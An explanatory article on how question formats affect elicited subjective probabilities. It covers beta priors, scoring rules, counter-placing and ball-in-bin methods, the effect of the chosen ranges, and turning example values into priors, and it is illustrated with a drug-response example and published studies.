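# Asking for imagined samples or for probabilities: how question formats affect subjective probability judgements

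## What a probability question asks for, and how answers are judged

Elicitation means getting a person to state beliefs in a form that others can use as probabilities. Engineers use it for nuclear installations, where each design is nearly unique and failure records are sparse, and medical statisticians use it when trial data are scarce. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces its theory to Frank Ramsey's 1926 work on probability as a personal degree of belief, and dates its serious use in decision-making to the 1960s and 1970s. Most interviewers ask for a probability or a closely related number. Others ask for something more concrete, such as a set of imagined cases, and work out the probabilities from the reply.

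Suppose that a company has developed a new drug and wants to know what share of patients will respond to it. Nobody knows yet, but a doctor who has treated the disease for years has some idea. An interviewer could put the matter to her in several ways:

- How probable is it that 30% of patients or fewer will respond?
- What share would you name, if the true share is as likely to lie above it as below it?
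- Out of 100 patients who take the drug, how many will respond?
- Name a share that could turn out to be the true one. Now name another, and another.
- Imagine that 20 patients took the drug and 15 responded. How many of the next 100 would you then expect to respond?

The first two questions are direct questions, which explicitly ask for a probability, a quantile, an interval or a parameter of a distribution. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, give almost the same two questions about a drug that might cause blood clots. The questions after the first two use a hypothetical sample, which is a set of imagined cases or values that a person supplies or reacts to, and that the interviewer treats as evidence of the person's beliefs. A method in which the person places counters in ranges of values also uses a hypothetical sample. Questions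 and statements that use counts, such as "how many out of 100", are in a frequency format.

All of these are meant to find out the doctor's subjective probabilities. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes something will happen or is true. Schools mostly teach a different definition, in which a probability is the share of times an event would occur in a long run of repetitions. O’Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertain Judgements*, argue that this frequency definition fails for most of what experts have to judge, because they are judging one-off things, such as a particular drug. Under the subjective definition, two doctors who know different things can give different probabilities for the same event without either making a mistake.

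A quantile is the value below which a stated proportion of a distribution lies, and the median is the 50% quantile. If the doctor sees one chance in four that fewer than 20% of patients will respond, then 20% is her 25% quantile. The interviewer can name a share of patients and ask how likely the true share is to fall below it, or he can name that probability and ask for the matching share. With enough such points he can draw her whole prior distribution, the probabilities she gives to the possible values of the unknown share before new data arrive. Her predictive distribution concerns what she could observe, such as the number of responders among the next 100 patients. Falconer and colleagues report an argument for asking about observable values, which is that experts know their field's data well but may find a model's parameters hard to think about. This approach makes more work for the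 analyst, who has to infer which beliefs about the parameters would fit the expert's predictions.

### The beta distribution

Statisticians often write the prior for an unknown share as a beta distribution, a curve over the shares from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix its shape. Its height at a share x is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹. The area under the curve between two shares is the probability that the true share lies between them; the heights are not probabilities. The mean of the curve is a/(a + b).

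The two numbers behave like counts of successes and failures. If the doctor starts from Beta(a, b) and then sees s patients respond and f fail to respond, Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, gives her the updated distribution Beta(a + s, b + f). O'Hagan and colleagues draw Beta(2, 4) as an example of a lopsided curve. It peaks at a share of 0.25, trails off to the right and has a mean of one third. If a doctor started with this distribution and three of her next four patients responded, her updated distribution would be Beta(5, 5), which has a mean of one half.

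The sum a + b therefore serves as the size of her equivalent prior sample, the imagined set of past observations that would carry as much information as her current knowledge. Reading a and b as counts is convenient but should not be taken too literally. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning that every share is equally likely, yet read as counts it would represent one success and one failure that no one has seen.

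### Variation among cases and uncertainty about a rate

Three doctors might all answer "50 out of 100" and mean different things. One is certain that the drug works in exactly half of patients. Another has seen similar drugs many times and has a Beta(50, 50) distribution for that proportion. The third has no idea how well the drug works and has a Beta(1, 1) distribution.

| Belief about the share who respond | Chance that the next patient responds | Middle 95% of the belief about the share | Standard deviation of responders in the next 100 |
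|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one half | 0.5 | 50% | 5 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.5 | about 40% to 60% | 7 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 29 |

Neither a single count nor a single probability for the next patient distinguishes the two doctors' beliefs, but the difference matters as soon as data come in. After ten responders in a row, the doctor with Beta(50, 50) would expect about 55% of later patients to respond, while the one with Beta(1, 1) would expect about 92%.

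The uncertainty in the table has two sources. Patients differ from one another, so even a doctor who knew the response rate could not say which of them will respond. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. The doctor may also not know the rate, and this epistemic uncertainty would disappear with enough data. O'Hagan and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an asthma drug. A patient's lung reading is the sum of the average for untreated patients, the average effect of the drug, that patient's deviation from the average, and the deviation of that particular measurement. Uncertainty about the two deviations is aleatory because they vary randomly, while uncertainty about the two averages is epistemic because they are fixed but unknown to the expert.

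Their other example is a timber company that wants to plant an unfamiliar species. If 30% of the trees on its land would yield more than 50 cubic metres, then a tree picked at random has a 0.3 probability of doing so. But the company's profit depends on the mean yield over all its trees, which is a single unknown number for that site. An expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 cubic metres as examples could be picturing three trees or making three guesses at the mean, and the analyst must know which. Specialists can also confuse a single outcome with a figure for the whole population. Falconer and colleagues ask for the probability that the *proportion* of patients with clots is at most 0.3, but write it with the symbol they had defined as the outcome for a single patient.

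### Four tests of an answer

A person's probabilities are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. One of these rules, the addition law, says that if events exclude each other, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a doctor gives 0.5 to a drug's response rate being below 30%, 0.4 to it being from 30% to 60%, and 0.3 to it being higher. These ranges cover every possible rate, so her probabilities should add up to 1. They add up to 1.2, so she has to change at least one of them. The interviewer can check this during the interview without knowing anything about the drug, but for the same reason the check can't show whether coherent probabilities are badly wrong.

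Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, events to which they give a 70% probability occur 70% of the time. To measure calibration, a researcher groups the occasions on which the person gave the same probability and compares that probability with how often the event occurred. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines a calibration score as the average gap between the two. For intervals, the researcher counts how many contain the true value. O'Hagan reports studies in which people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure of, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges contained the true value.

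He is cautious about interpreting that. Researchers may pick quantities with surprising values, in which case a low hit rate doesn't show overconfidence. People may also treat "95%" as a loose phrase for "very likely". In a small exercise he ran, course participants played a taxi driver and gave an upper limit for how long an airport trip would take. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes, whether he had asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of.

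When the true answer is on record, as with a city's population, the researcher can measure how far a person's answer falls from it. In textbook problems about medical tests, the true answer can be calculated from the numbers given. This measure of accuracy is the easiest to understand, but a large error may come from either a poor question or a person who knows little.

A scoring rule rates each stated probability against what happened. The best known is the quadratic or Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A doctor who says 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the patient responds and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if the patient does not. (Some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), add up the squares for every possible outcome, which doubles these figures.) If the doctor really believes 0.7, her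 expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she said 0.9 to sound decisive, it would rise to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and saying 0.5 would also raise it to 0.25. A rule is strictly proper when honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits a definition of proper rules to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

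The Brier score reflects discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, as well as calibration. Suppose that 30% of patients respond. One doctor gives every patient a probability of 0.3. Another gives half of the patients 0.1 and the other half 0.5, which are the true rates in the two halves. Both doctors are perfectly calibrated, but the first doctor's answers don't show which patients are more likely to respond. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) also points out that perfectly calibrated answers can be uninformative in this way. The doctors' average Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.17. *Calibration in Context* gives the general formula: the average score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty already present in the outcomes. Miscalibration is zero for both doctors, so the difference of 0.04 is entirely due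 to discrimination.

Economists use scoring rules to pay people as well as to grade them. *A penny for your thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) surveys payment methods designed to encourage truthful reports and gives a new justification for the quadratic rule. The arithmetic above assumes that people care only about their expected score. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer to give an answer closer to 0.5 than her true belief, because the payment varies least at 0.5.

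### Beliefs with no known true value

Three of these tests need an outcome, and an elicited prior often has none. The company asks the doctor because the response rate is unknown. If a trial later establishes the rate, it provides only one outcome for one prior, which is far too little to measure calibration.

Elicitation aims to record what the doctor believes, but there is no independent record of her belief to check the result against. If she is misinformed, she will score badly even when the interviewer captures her views perfectly. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) lists four criteria from earlier work: whether a method captures the true belief, whether it gives the same prior when repeated, whether it responds when beliefs change, and what resources it requires. Mikkola and colleagues think the first may be the hardest to assess. An expert's own verdict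 on her prior and the speed of her answers are both unreliable guides, because her verdict may share the prior's biases and a quick answer may mean that she gave up. They suggest teaching participants from data that a known model has produced, then checking whether the elicitation method recovers what the participants should have learned. This test works only if people did learn what the data showed. Very few projects have compared several methods of prior elicitation, and the earliest that Mikkola and colleagues cite is Winkler's, from 1967.

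Winkler doubted that a person has a true prior to recover. He thought people build a distribution from their knowledge while answering, so different questions may lead to different priors. Drawing on psychology, O'Hagan and colleagues similarly conclude that people form such judgements "on the fly" and that the context of the question affects them.

In one of O'Hagan's classroom experiments, the order of two questions affected the answers to both. He asked participants for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered in each order. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. The participants were whoever took his courses, but he assigned the order at random, and the pattern held in all ten courses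 with a single exception. Someone who thinks people have ready-made beliefs could argue that the first number distorted the reported probabilities without changing the beliefs, and the experiment cannot rule that out. But if Winkler is right, a difference between the answers to two formats does not by itself show that either is a misreport. Researchers then have to judge the answers by their coherence, or use tasks with a known answer.

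### Information, answer and object

Experiments that compare formats can change how the researcher presents the information, how the person must express the answer, and the object of the question, which may be one event or a class of events. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, treat all three as independent. A percentage can describe one patient ("a 10% chance of infection") or a group ("10% of people are infected"), and so can whole numbers ("10 of 100 chances", "10 of 100 people"). A question about a group also involves a reference class, the set of similar cases among which someone counts.

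In *A statistical taxonomy and another “chance” for natural frequencies*, Barton, Mousavi and Stevens (2007) complained that researchers often confuse these. Brase, Cosmides and Tooby write that untrained people follow many principles of probability when the information comes as frequencies and when the task is to compute a frequency "instead of the probability of a single event". They are right to list two conditions, but the second changes both the form of the answer and the object.

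Casscells and colleagues told physicians that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, then asked for the chance, as a percentage, that a person who tests positive has the disease. Only 18% gave the right answer, about 2%. Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the problem in counts of people, asked "how many people who test positive" have the disease, and left two blanks for "__ out of __". This time 72% were right. Their version changed the form of the information, the form of the answer, and what the question was about, from one person's chance to a number of people. It also stated that the test catches every case, which the original had left unsaid. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't show which change raised the share of correct answers.

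The term "natural frequencies" carries the same risk. In the narrower sense, it refers only to the information in a problem, given as counts from one whole group split step by step into subgroups, so that the base rate, here 1 in 1,000, stays visible. Johnson and Tubau use the term only for problems that also ask for the answer as a pair of whole numbers.

In one cleaner comparison, described by Johnson and Tubau, Ayal and Beyth-Marom gave everyone percentages and a problem that needed a single subtraction, and varied the form of the answer. Among people less at ease with numbers, around 60% were right when they answered in percentages and around 34% when they had to answer in frequencies, presumably because they had to convert the percentages. Evidence on the effect of changing only the object of the question is less settled. When the information was in percentages, Evans and colleagues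 found no difference between asking about a single event and asking about a proportion of a sample, but a later re-analysis of another team's data found fewer correct answers to problems that focused on individuals.

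## Placing counters in ranges to show a whole distribution

An interviewer can build up the doctor's prior distribution by asking for one quantile after another, but he can also hand her some counters and ask her to lay the whole distribution out. He first draws a row of ranges that together cover every possible response rate. He gives her 20 counters, tells her that each stands for a 5% chance, and asks her to put more of them where she thinks the true rate is more likely to lie. She can move them about until the picture looks right to her. Suppose she ends with this layout:

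| Response rate | 0–10% | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30–40% | 40–50% | 50–60% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Running total | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

A quarter of the counters lie below 20%, so that is her 25% quantile. If the six counters between 20% and 30% represent an even spread, half of the distribution lies below about 28%, which is her median. Removing one counter from each end leaves 18 of the 20 between 10% and 50%, which is her 90% interval. To get the mean, the interviewer treats each counter as lying at the midpoint of its range: (1 × 5 + 4 × 15 + 6 × 25 + 5 × 35 + 3 × 45 + 1 × 55) / 20 = 29%. If he wants a smooth curve, he can use Beta(3.5, 8.5), which has nearly the same mean and spread, so her layout carries about as much information as 12 imagined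 patients.

Counters prevent some mistakes. Wherever the doctor places them, her probabilities add up to 1, and she cannot make a rate below 30% more likely than a rate below 40%. But counters also limit her precision, since 20 counters cannot show a probability between 0 and 5%, and 100 counters cannot show one between 0 and 1%. They also don't show where in each range the probability lies.

The interviewer has to explain what a counter stands for. In the example, each counter stands for a twentieth of the doctor's belief about one unknown number. If he had asked her to place the lung readings of 20 patients, each counter would stand for one patient, and the spread would show how much patients differ. As with the timber yields, the analyst must know which of the two the counters represent.

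### From poker chips to software

The earliest example that Goldstein and Rothschild could find for *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014) is in a 1976 *Harvard Business Review* article by Kabus. People divided 100% among possible values of an interest rate in a year's time, from 4% to 6.75%. Kabus used poker chips for this, according to Decision Science News' *A JavaScript library for adding distribution builders to your experiments*. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has for decades asked professional economists similar questions about inflation, and they write down a probability for each range.

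Goldstein, Sharpe and Blythe moved the chips to a computer screen in 2000. In their Distribution Builder, a person drags 100 markers into fixed ranges and cannot submit until all are in place. Goldstein and colleagues later reported that people gave similar layouts when they repeated the task, and that the layouts predicted people's attitudes to risk up to a year ahead. Delavande and Rohwedder (2008) made a simpler version for internet surveys, in which people click to add or remove balls from a fixed supply, such as 20, and see how many they have left. *A Bayesian Cognition Approach* (Kim and colleagues, 2019) used balls and bins to study how people read charts. Statisticians who interview experts call the procedure the roulette method, because laying chips on a grid looks like placing bets.

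### Rebuilding a distribution from memory

Until 2014 there was little evidence on whether these methods worked better than direct questions, because researchers rarely knew what the right distribution was. Goldstein and Rothschild solved that problem by controlling what people saw. They recruited 619 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to imagine a huge bag of ping-pong balls, each marked with a number from 1 to 10. The computer then showed them 100 numbers from the bag, one at a time, for 0.6 seconds each. Each person saw one of six distributions, such as a flat one, a symmetrical hump or one bunched at one end, in one of two random orders.

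Participants next imagined that the 100 balls went back into the bag and that someone drew another 100. One group built the new draw by clicking to put 100 balls into ten on-screen columns, numbered 1 to 10. A separate group pictured the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and typed the values of the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th. These are quantiles, though the instructions did not use that word. Other groups stated only a mean or an average, or gave the values that they were 90% certain a single new ball would not fall below or rise above. The researchers took the correct answers from the 100 numbers each person had seen, after checking by simulation that a new draw should give the same answers once rounded.

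| Measure (values run from 1 to 10) | Placing balls | Stating quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of a person's answer | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error after averaging people's answers | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| Average shift when the numbers came in another order | 0.4 | 1.2 |

People who typed in quantiles squeezed them towards the middle. When the true value was one unit higher, their answers rose by only about half a unit on average, while the figures read off the ball layouts rose by 0.91. This also made their intervals too narrow. Intervals meant to hold 80% of the true distribution held an average of about 82% when people placed balls and 48% when they stated quantiles. When people stated the two limits directly, the average was only 65%, even after Goldstein and Rothschild had dropped muddled answers.

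Only about 40% of the people who stated quantiles gave values that rose in the right order. Among that 40%, individual errors were still 26% larger than among the people who placed balls, but the average answers were just as accurate. Part of the advantage of placing balls is therefore that people cannot give values in the wrong order. A survey that must discard 60% of its answers needs two and a half times as many participants to get the same number of usable ones.

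Goldstein and Rothschild suspect that people remembered the numbers fairly well but lost accuracy when they had to express what they remembered as a quantile. Placing 100 balls may also have made people search their memory for extreme values as well as typical ones. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

The task suited the ball method. There was one column for each of the ten possible values, so nobody had to choose the ranges. Participants had also just watched a sequence of 100 cases, and they answered by rebuilding a tally of 100 cases. Goldstein and Rothschild chose this presentation partly because earlier research suggested that people register frequencies accurately and with little effort. A doctor judging a new drug has no such sequence to remember. She has to combine evidence from similar drugs, the biology of the disease and a few early reports into a distribution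 for one unknown rate.

It is also unclear which feature of the ball format helped. The two main groups saw the same information and answered about a future draw of 100, so the comparison is cleaner than most between percentages and frequencies. But the groups differed in whether they answered in counts, whether they saw a picture of their answer, how many entries they made and whether the software kept the total at 100. The result therefore supports the format as a whole but doesn't show that counts were responsible.

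Later work has also supported the package. Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner's *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions* compared seven graphical interfaces with the traditional questions, and even the most complicated interfaces took people less time and gave more accurate results. *Eliciting Expectations* (2024) reports a similar test with percentage changes, such as investment returns. People asked directly for the mean gave noisy answers that were much too high, while those who built a distribution gave more accurate means and volatilities. But people reported differences between distributions accurately with either method, so a researcher who only wants to know which of two investments someone considers riskier may not need the longer procedure.

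### Five question formats in an online survey

A direct method won in the next large comparison. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmueller (2021), in *Eliciting beliefs as distributions in online surveys*, recruited about 3,600 people on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 100 simulated election results, at about half a second per result. The vote shares came from one of four beta distributions, centred on either one half or two thirds, and either narrow or wide. Each person then described their expectations in one of five formats:

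- **Manski's questions.** The person names the most likely vote share, a lower bound and an upper bound, then gives the probability of a result below the lower bound and of one above the upper bound. The economist Charles Manski proposed this format.
- **Quantiles.** The person names the median and the two quartiles, then sees the four resulting ranges and can change the answers if the ranges do not seem equally likely.
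- **Balls in bins.** The person places 100 balls in ranges that are five percentage points wide.
- **Fixed intervals, wide and narrow.** In these two formats, the person names the most likely share, then gives the probability of a result below 40% and of one above 60%, or below 45% and above 55%.

The researchers fitted a beta distribution to the answers and calculated its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which measures the mismatch between the two and is zero when they are identical. They based their main results on the people who passed two attention checks, about 60% of the sample.

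| Format | Mismatch of the group's average belief, summed over four distributions | Median mismatch of one person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Manski's questions | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Quantiles | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Balls in bins | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Fixed intervals, wide | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Fixed intervals, narrow | 1.48 | 0.93 |

Manski's questions performed best on both measures, but balls in bins did nearly as well when Leemann and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each person's answers. For both symmetrical distributions, the typical person who placed balls came closer to the truth than the typical person in any other group. More than half of the balls' total in the middle column comes from one condition, the narrow distribution centred on two thirds. In that condition, the average belief of the people who placed balls had a mean of about 60%, while Manski's questions recovered the true 67%.

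The results also suggest that Goldstein and Rothschild compared the balls with a weak alternative. Their participants typed in seven quantiles and had no chance to notice contradictions in their answers. When Leemann and colleagues removed the final check from their own quantile questions, the mismatch rose from 0.13 to 0.98 in one lopsided condition. A direct question with a good check, or one that lets people pick their own bounds, may do as well as a picture. Manski's questions also need no special programming. People who got them finished the survey in a median of 170 seconds, against 199 for balls in bins, although the differences in time among the five formats were not statistically significant.

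In a further survey, some months before the 2020 election, 500 people gave their expectations for Donald Trump's share of the popular vote. The standard deviation of the average belief was 13 percentage points with balls in bins and about 5 with Manski's questions. Leemann and colleagues considered the wider figure implausible because vote shares in presidential elections vary so little. But that doesn't show which figure was closer to the participants' actual beliefs, which were unknown. Their analysis assumed that each belief has a single peak, but they acknowledge that balls have one clear advantage: a person who expects one of two quite different results can show both peaks with balls but not with Manski's questions.

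### Wider intervals and confidence

The studies O'Hagan reported, in which people's ranges missed the truth too often, are part of a large literature on interval overconfidence, or overprecision. Goldstein and Rothschild cite a review in which 90% intervals often contained the true answer half the time or less. In 2010 Haran, Moore and Morewedge proposed a remedy called the Subjective Probability Interval Estimate, or SPIES. The person sees a set of ranges that covers every possible answer and gives each range a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The researcher then calculates a 90% interval from these probabilities instead of asking the person for one.

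Haran and colleagues randomly assigned people either to this task or to stating a 90% interval directly. The intervals calculated from the task were wider and contained the right answer more often. The usual explanation is that the ranges make people consider outcomes they would not otherwise have thought of, and so realise their best guess could be wrong.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, pointed out another possibility, that people may fill in a range because they feel they are supposed to. A football fan who is sure that a team will score more than six points may still give 3% to a range labelled "6 points or fewer". A few such entries would widen her interval without making her any less sure of her prediction. Haran and colleagues could not rule this out because they had measured confidence in different ways in their two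 groups.

Hu and Simmons therefore measured everybody's confidence in the same way. In ten preregistered studies, online participants predicted sports results or other people's preferences. Some participants spread probabilities over ranges by moving a slider for each one, and others did not. All of them then said how confident they were in their prediction. The researchers expected spreading probabilities over ranges to reduce confidence, but it usually increased it a little.

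In one study, 583 football fans predicted how many points a team would score and then gave the probability that their prediction was within five points of the actual score. They were within five points 38% of the time, but their average estimate was about 60%. Fans who had spread probabilities over ranges gave estimates about four percentage points higher than those who had only made a prediction. The increase was similar in a study of 1,816 people who predicted preferences, whether they filled in the ranges before or after making their prediction. Filling in the ranges did not make their predictions more accurate. Another study, of 1,213 people, found no effect.

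The last two studies tested why confidence rose. People who assigned probabilities to the ranges became about five percentage points more confident, but people who only ticked the ranges they thought possible became no more confident. Most people put a large share of the probability close to their own prediction, and Hu and Simmons think this reassured them. Among participants who ticked the possible ranges first and assigned probabilities on the next page, more than 60% gave some probability to a range they had left unticked.

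Both findings about ranges can be true. Hu and Simmons also found, in most of the studies where they could check, that the intervals they calculated from ranges were wider than the intervals people stated. A company that needs an interval more likely to contain the true response rate therefore still has a reason to use ranges. But the extra width does not necessarily mean that its doctor has become more doubtful, since some of it may come from outcomes she considers impossible. The participants in these studies were not experts, and they used sliders rather than counters, which might have a different effect. The increase in confidence also shrank as people made more predictions, so it may matter less in a long interview.

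### Sliders, counters and drawn curves

Sliders and counters can produce different distributions from the same knowledge. In *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, Hu and Simmons (2024) compared the Distribution Builder with sliders in ten preregistered studies with 14,553 participants. Most of the tasks tested recall, according to their early report on the project, *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?* (2020). For example, people saw 50 heart rates or the fuel economy of 50 cars, and then reproduced the distribution. The main measure was the average gap between the amount a person put in each range and the correct amount.

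The Distribution Builder was more accurate than sliders, except when the true distribution had a long right tail, where the results were mixed. In the first study, with 1,276 people, the average error for a symmetrical set of cars was 2.85 with the Distribution Builder and 3.16 with sliders. For a set with a long right tail, sliders were more accurate, with an average error of 3.16 compared with 3.43 for the Distribution Builder.

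The reason seems to be where people begin. Slider users more often started with the lowest range and worked upwards, putting too much in it before reaching the others. This habit does little harm if most of the values are low. Hu and Simmons tested this explanation by reversing the sliders for some people, so that the highest range came first. As expected, the sliders were then clearly worse than the Distribution Builder for distributions with a right tail, and no longer worse for those with a left tail.

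Hu and Simmons also compared answers from both tools with the flat answer of a person who ignores the numbers and puts the same amount in every range. For the symmetrical set of cars, the average error with the Distribution Builder was 60% of the flat answer's error. For most of the lopsided distributions, it was between 80% and 97%. In a study that used the COVID-19 testing rates of 20 US states, the flat answer was twice as accurate as the average participant for one of the two distributions, although that distribution was itself nearly flat. These results make people look much less accurate than the averages that Goldstein and Rothschild reported. Even with the better of the two tools, one person's layout can be poor, and averaging several people's layouts helps.

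Part of the error may come from entering the answer. Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, isolated that part by giving participants 15 or 45 seconds to copy a distribution that stayed on the screen. The study had about 90 Mechanical Turk workers for each of four interfaces. Depending on the interface, they typed a number for each range, moved a slider for each range, adjusted a ready-made bell curve with three handles, or drew a curve by clicking to create points and dragging them. The last interface, called Click-and-Drag, was new. Each person copied 24 distributions, which had 7, 15 or 30 ranges and shapes from a simple hump to an irregular outline. A perfect copy scored 100, and a copy with a tenth of the probability in the wrong ranges scored 80. More accurate copies earned more money.

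Click-and-Drag was the most accurate interface overall and the quickest, and fewer of its users gave up. Typing and sliders became much harder as the number of ranges grew, because each range needed its own entry, while a curve takes about the same effort to draw over 7 ranges as over 30. The bell curve came out ahead only when people had 15 seconds to copy an irregular shape. Crosetto and de Haan did not include the Distribution Builder, so their results do not show whether drawing a curve is better than placing counters. Copying a picture also involves no judgement about an uncertain quantity. The same people were then asked to predict the temperature in New York on a future 4 July. The drawn distributions were smoother than the others, but a smooth curve is not necessarily closer to what a person thinks.

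### How the choice of ranges changes the answer

All these interfaces except Manski's questions and the quantile questions depend on ranges somebody else has chosen, and the choice affects the result. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, called this partition dependence. They proposed that people start by treating all the ranges as equally likely, then adjust too little towards what they believe. They found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

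The doctor believes that there is a 0.25 probability of a response rate below 20%, 0.55 of a rate between 20% and 40%, and 0.20 of a higher one. Suppose that her answers end up 30% of the way from these beliefs to an even spread across the ranges she is offered. If the interviewer offers just those three ranges, an even spread puts one third of the probability above 40%, so she reports 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.24 for a rate above 40%. If he divides the top range into three (40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%), an even spread puts three fifths of the probability above 40%, and she reports 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32, although her belief hasn't changed. Both sets of answers add up to 1, so checking either set for coherence would not reveal the distortion.

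Hu and Simmons found a real case of about this size in one of the studies of sliders and counters, which had 1,573 participants. Some participants saw ranges of equal width and others saw ranges of unequal width. For the unequal version, they divided the higher values into more ranges than the lower ones, so that a symmetrical set of values would look bunched into the lower ranges on the screen. The true mean was 28 in both cases. Participants who used the Distribution Builder produced an average mean of 26.1 with the equal ranges and 32.1 with the unequal ones. With sliders, the figures were 25.5 and 31.6. Changing the ranges moved the answer by about six units, while changing from counters to sliders moved it by less than one.

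The same pull towards an even spread could explain where the balls failed for Leemann and colleagues. Their ranges ran from 25% to 85%, so an even spread would have a mean of 55%. Participants who had seen results centred on 67% gave an average distribution centred on 60%, between the two. This explanation is only plausible, because the researchers describe the result as a bias towards one half and did not vary the ranges. It would not apply in the same way to Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment, because their ten columns were the ten values a ball could have.

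Surveys of inflation face the problem on a larger scale. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks American consumers to assign probabilities to ten ranges, five for rising prices and five for falling prices. Someone who spread the probability evenly would be predicting zero inflation on average. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, a 2024 working paper, compares answers in ranges with answers to questions about scenarios in a large survey of American households. The same people gave different distributions for inflation depending on the question, and the difference was smaller for unemployment. The paper attributes the differences partly to priming by the ranges.

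One way to avoid fixed ranges is to let people set the parameters of a curve. In the 2025 study *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, participants named the lowest and highest inflation they thought possible, then moved two sliders to set the mean and variance of a beta distribution between those limits. Compared with the New York Fed's ranges, the sliders produced higher expected inflation and much smaller standard deviations, as one would expect if the ranges had been pulling answers towards an even spread around zero. Participants found the sliders easier and more engaging, and the distributions matched their beliefs better on several measures.

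This result favours asking directly, although participants had a lot of help, since they could adjust a graph without knowing what a variance is. It doesn't show that the narrower distributions are correct, because the participants' true beliefs were unknown. The two sliders also restrict the shape of the distribution. Someone who expects inflation of either 2% or 8%, depending on whether a war breaks out, can put counters in two separate places, but no setting of the sliders will produce two humps in the middle of the scale.

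Paying people for accuracy may not remove the influence of a question's design. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that even with suitable incentives, reported beliefs in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official inflation surveys depend on an uninformative default created by the question's design. An interviewer who has to use fixed ranges can at least measure their effect by giving each half of a group a different set of ranges and comparing the probabilities they give to the same event.

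## Naming example values one at a time

An interviewer can keep his choice of ranges from affecting the answer by not using ranges. He asks the doctor to name a response rate that could be the true one, then another, and treats her examples as draws from her prior distribution. He gives her no numbers to anchor on, but the result depends on which examples happen to occur to her.

### From five examples to a beta distribution

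Suppose that she names 15%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 50%. Their mean, m, is 0.30. Their variance, v, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.015. A beta distribution with mean m has a variance of m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so the analyst can work backwards to a and b:

- a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1
- a = m(a + b)
- b = (1 − m)(a + b)

For the doctor, m(1 − m)/v is 0.21/0.015 = 14. Subtracting 1 gives a + b = 13, so her distribution is Beta(3.9, 9.1). Her examples carry about as much information as 13 imagined patients, close to the 12 from her counters. Statisticians call this calculation the method of moments. *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (Kim, Walls and colleagues, 2019) used it to turn five example proportions from each person into a prior.

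A single example can change the result a great deal. If the doctor had said 40% instead of 50%, the mean would have dropped only to 28%, but a + b would have risen from 13 to about 22. Chance alone produces differences of this size. Even if she drew perfectly at random from a bell-shaped belief, the variance of five draws would lie between about a tenth of the true variance and more than twice it 95% of the time.

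Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each value from 0 to 100, and gave more weight to values with higher ratings. They reasoned that repeating a value to show that it was likely would be tedious. Weights make sense if the doctor is listing different possibilities. If she is naming rates at random, the likely ones already come up more often, so weighting them counts their likelihood twice. With confidence ratings of 30, 60, 80, 60 and 20, her five examples would count as about 22 imagined patients instead of 13. The interviewer therefore has to tell her which of the two to do.

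The formula fails if she names the same rate five times, because the variance is then zero. Kim and colleagues gave people who did this a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, though they also checked other ways of handling these answers. A doctor who says "30%" five times may be quite certain, but a flat prior would treat her as knowing nothing.

### Sixty values in two minutes

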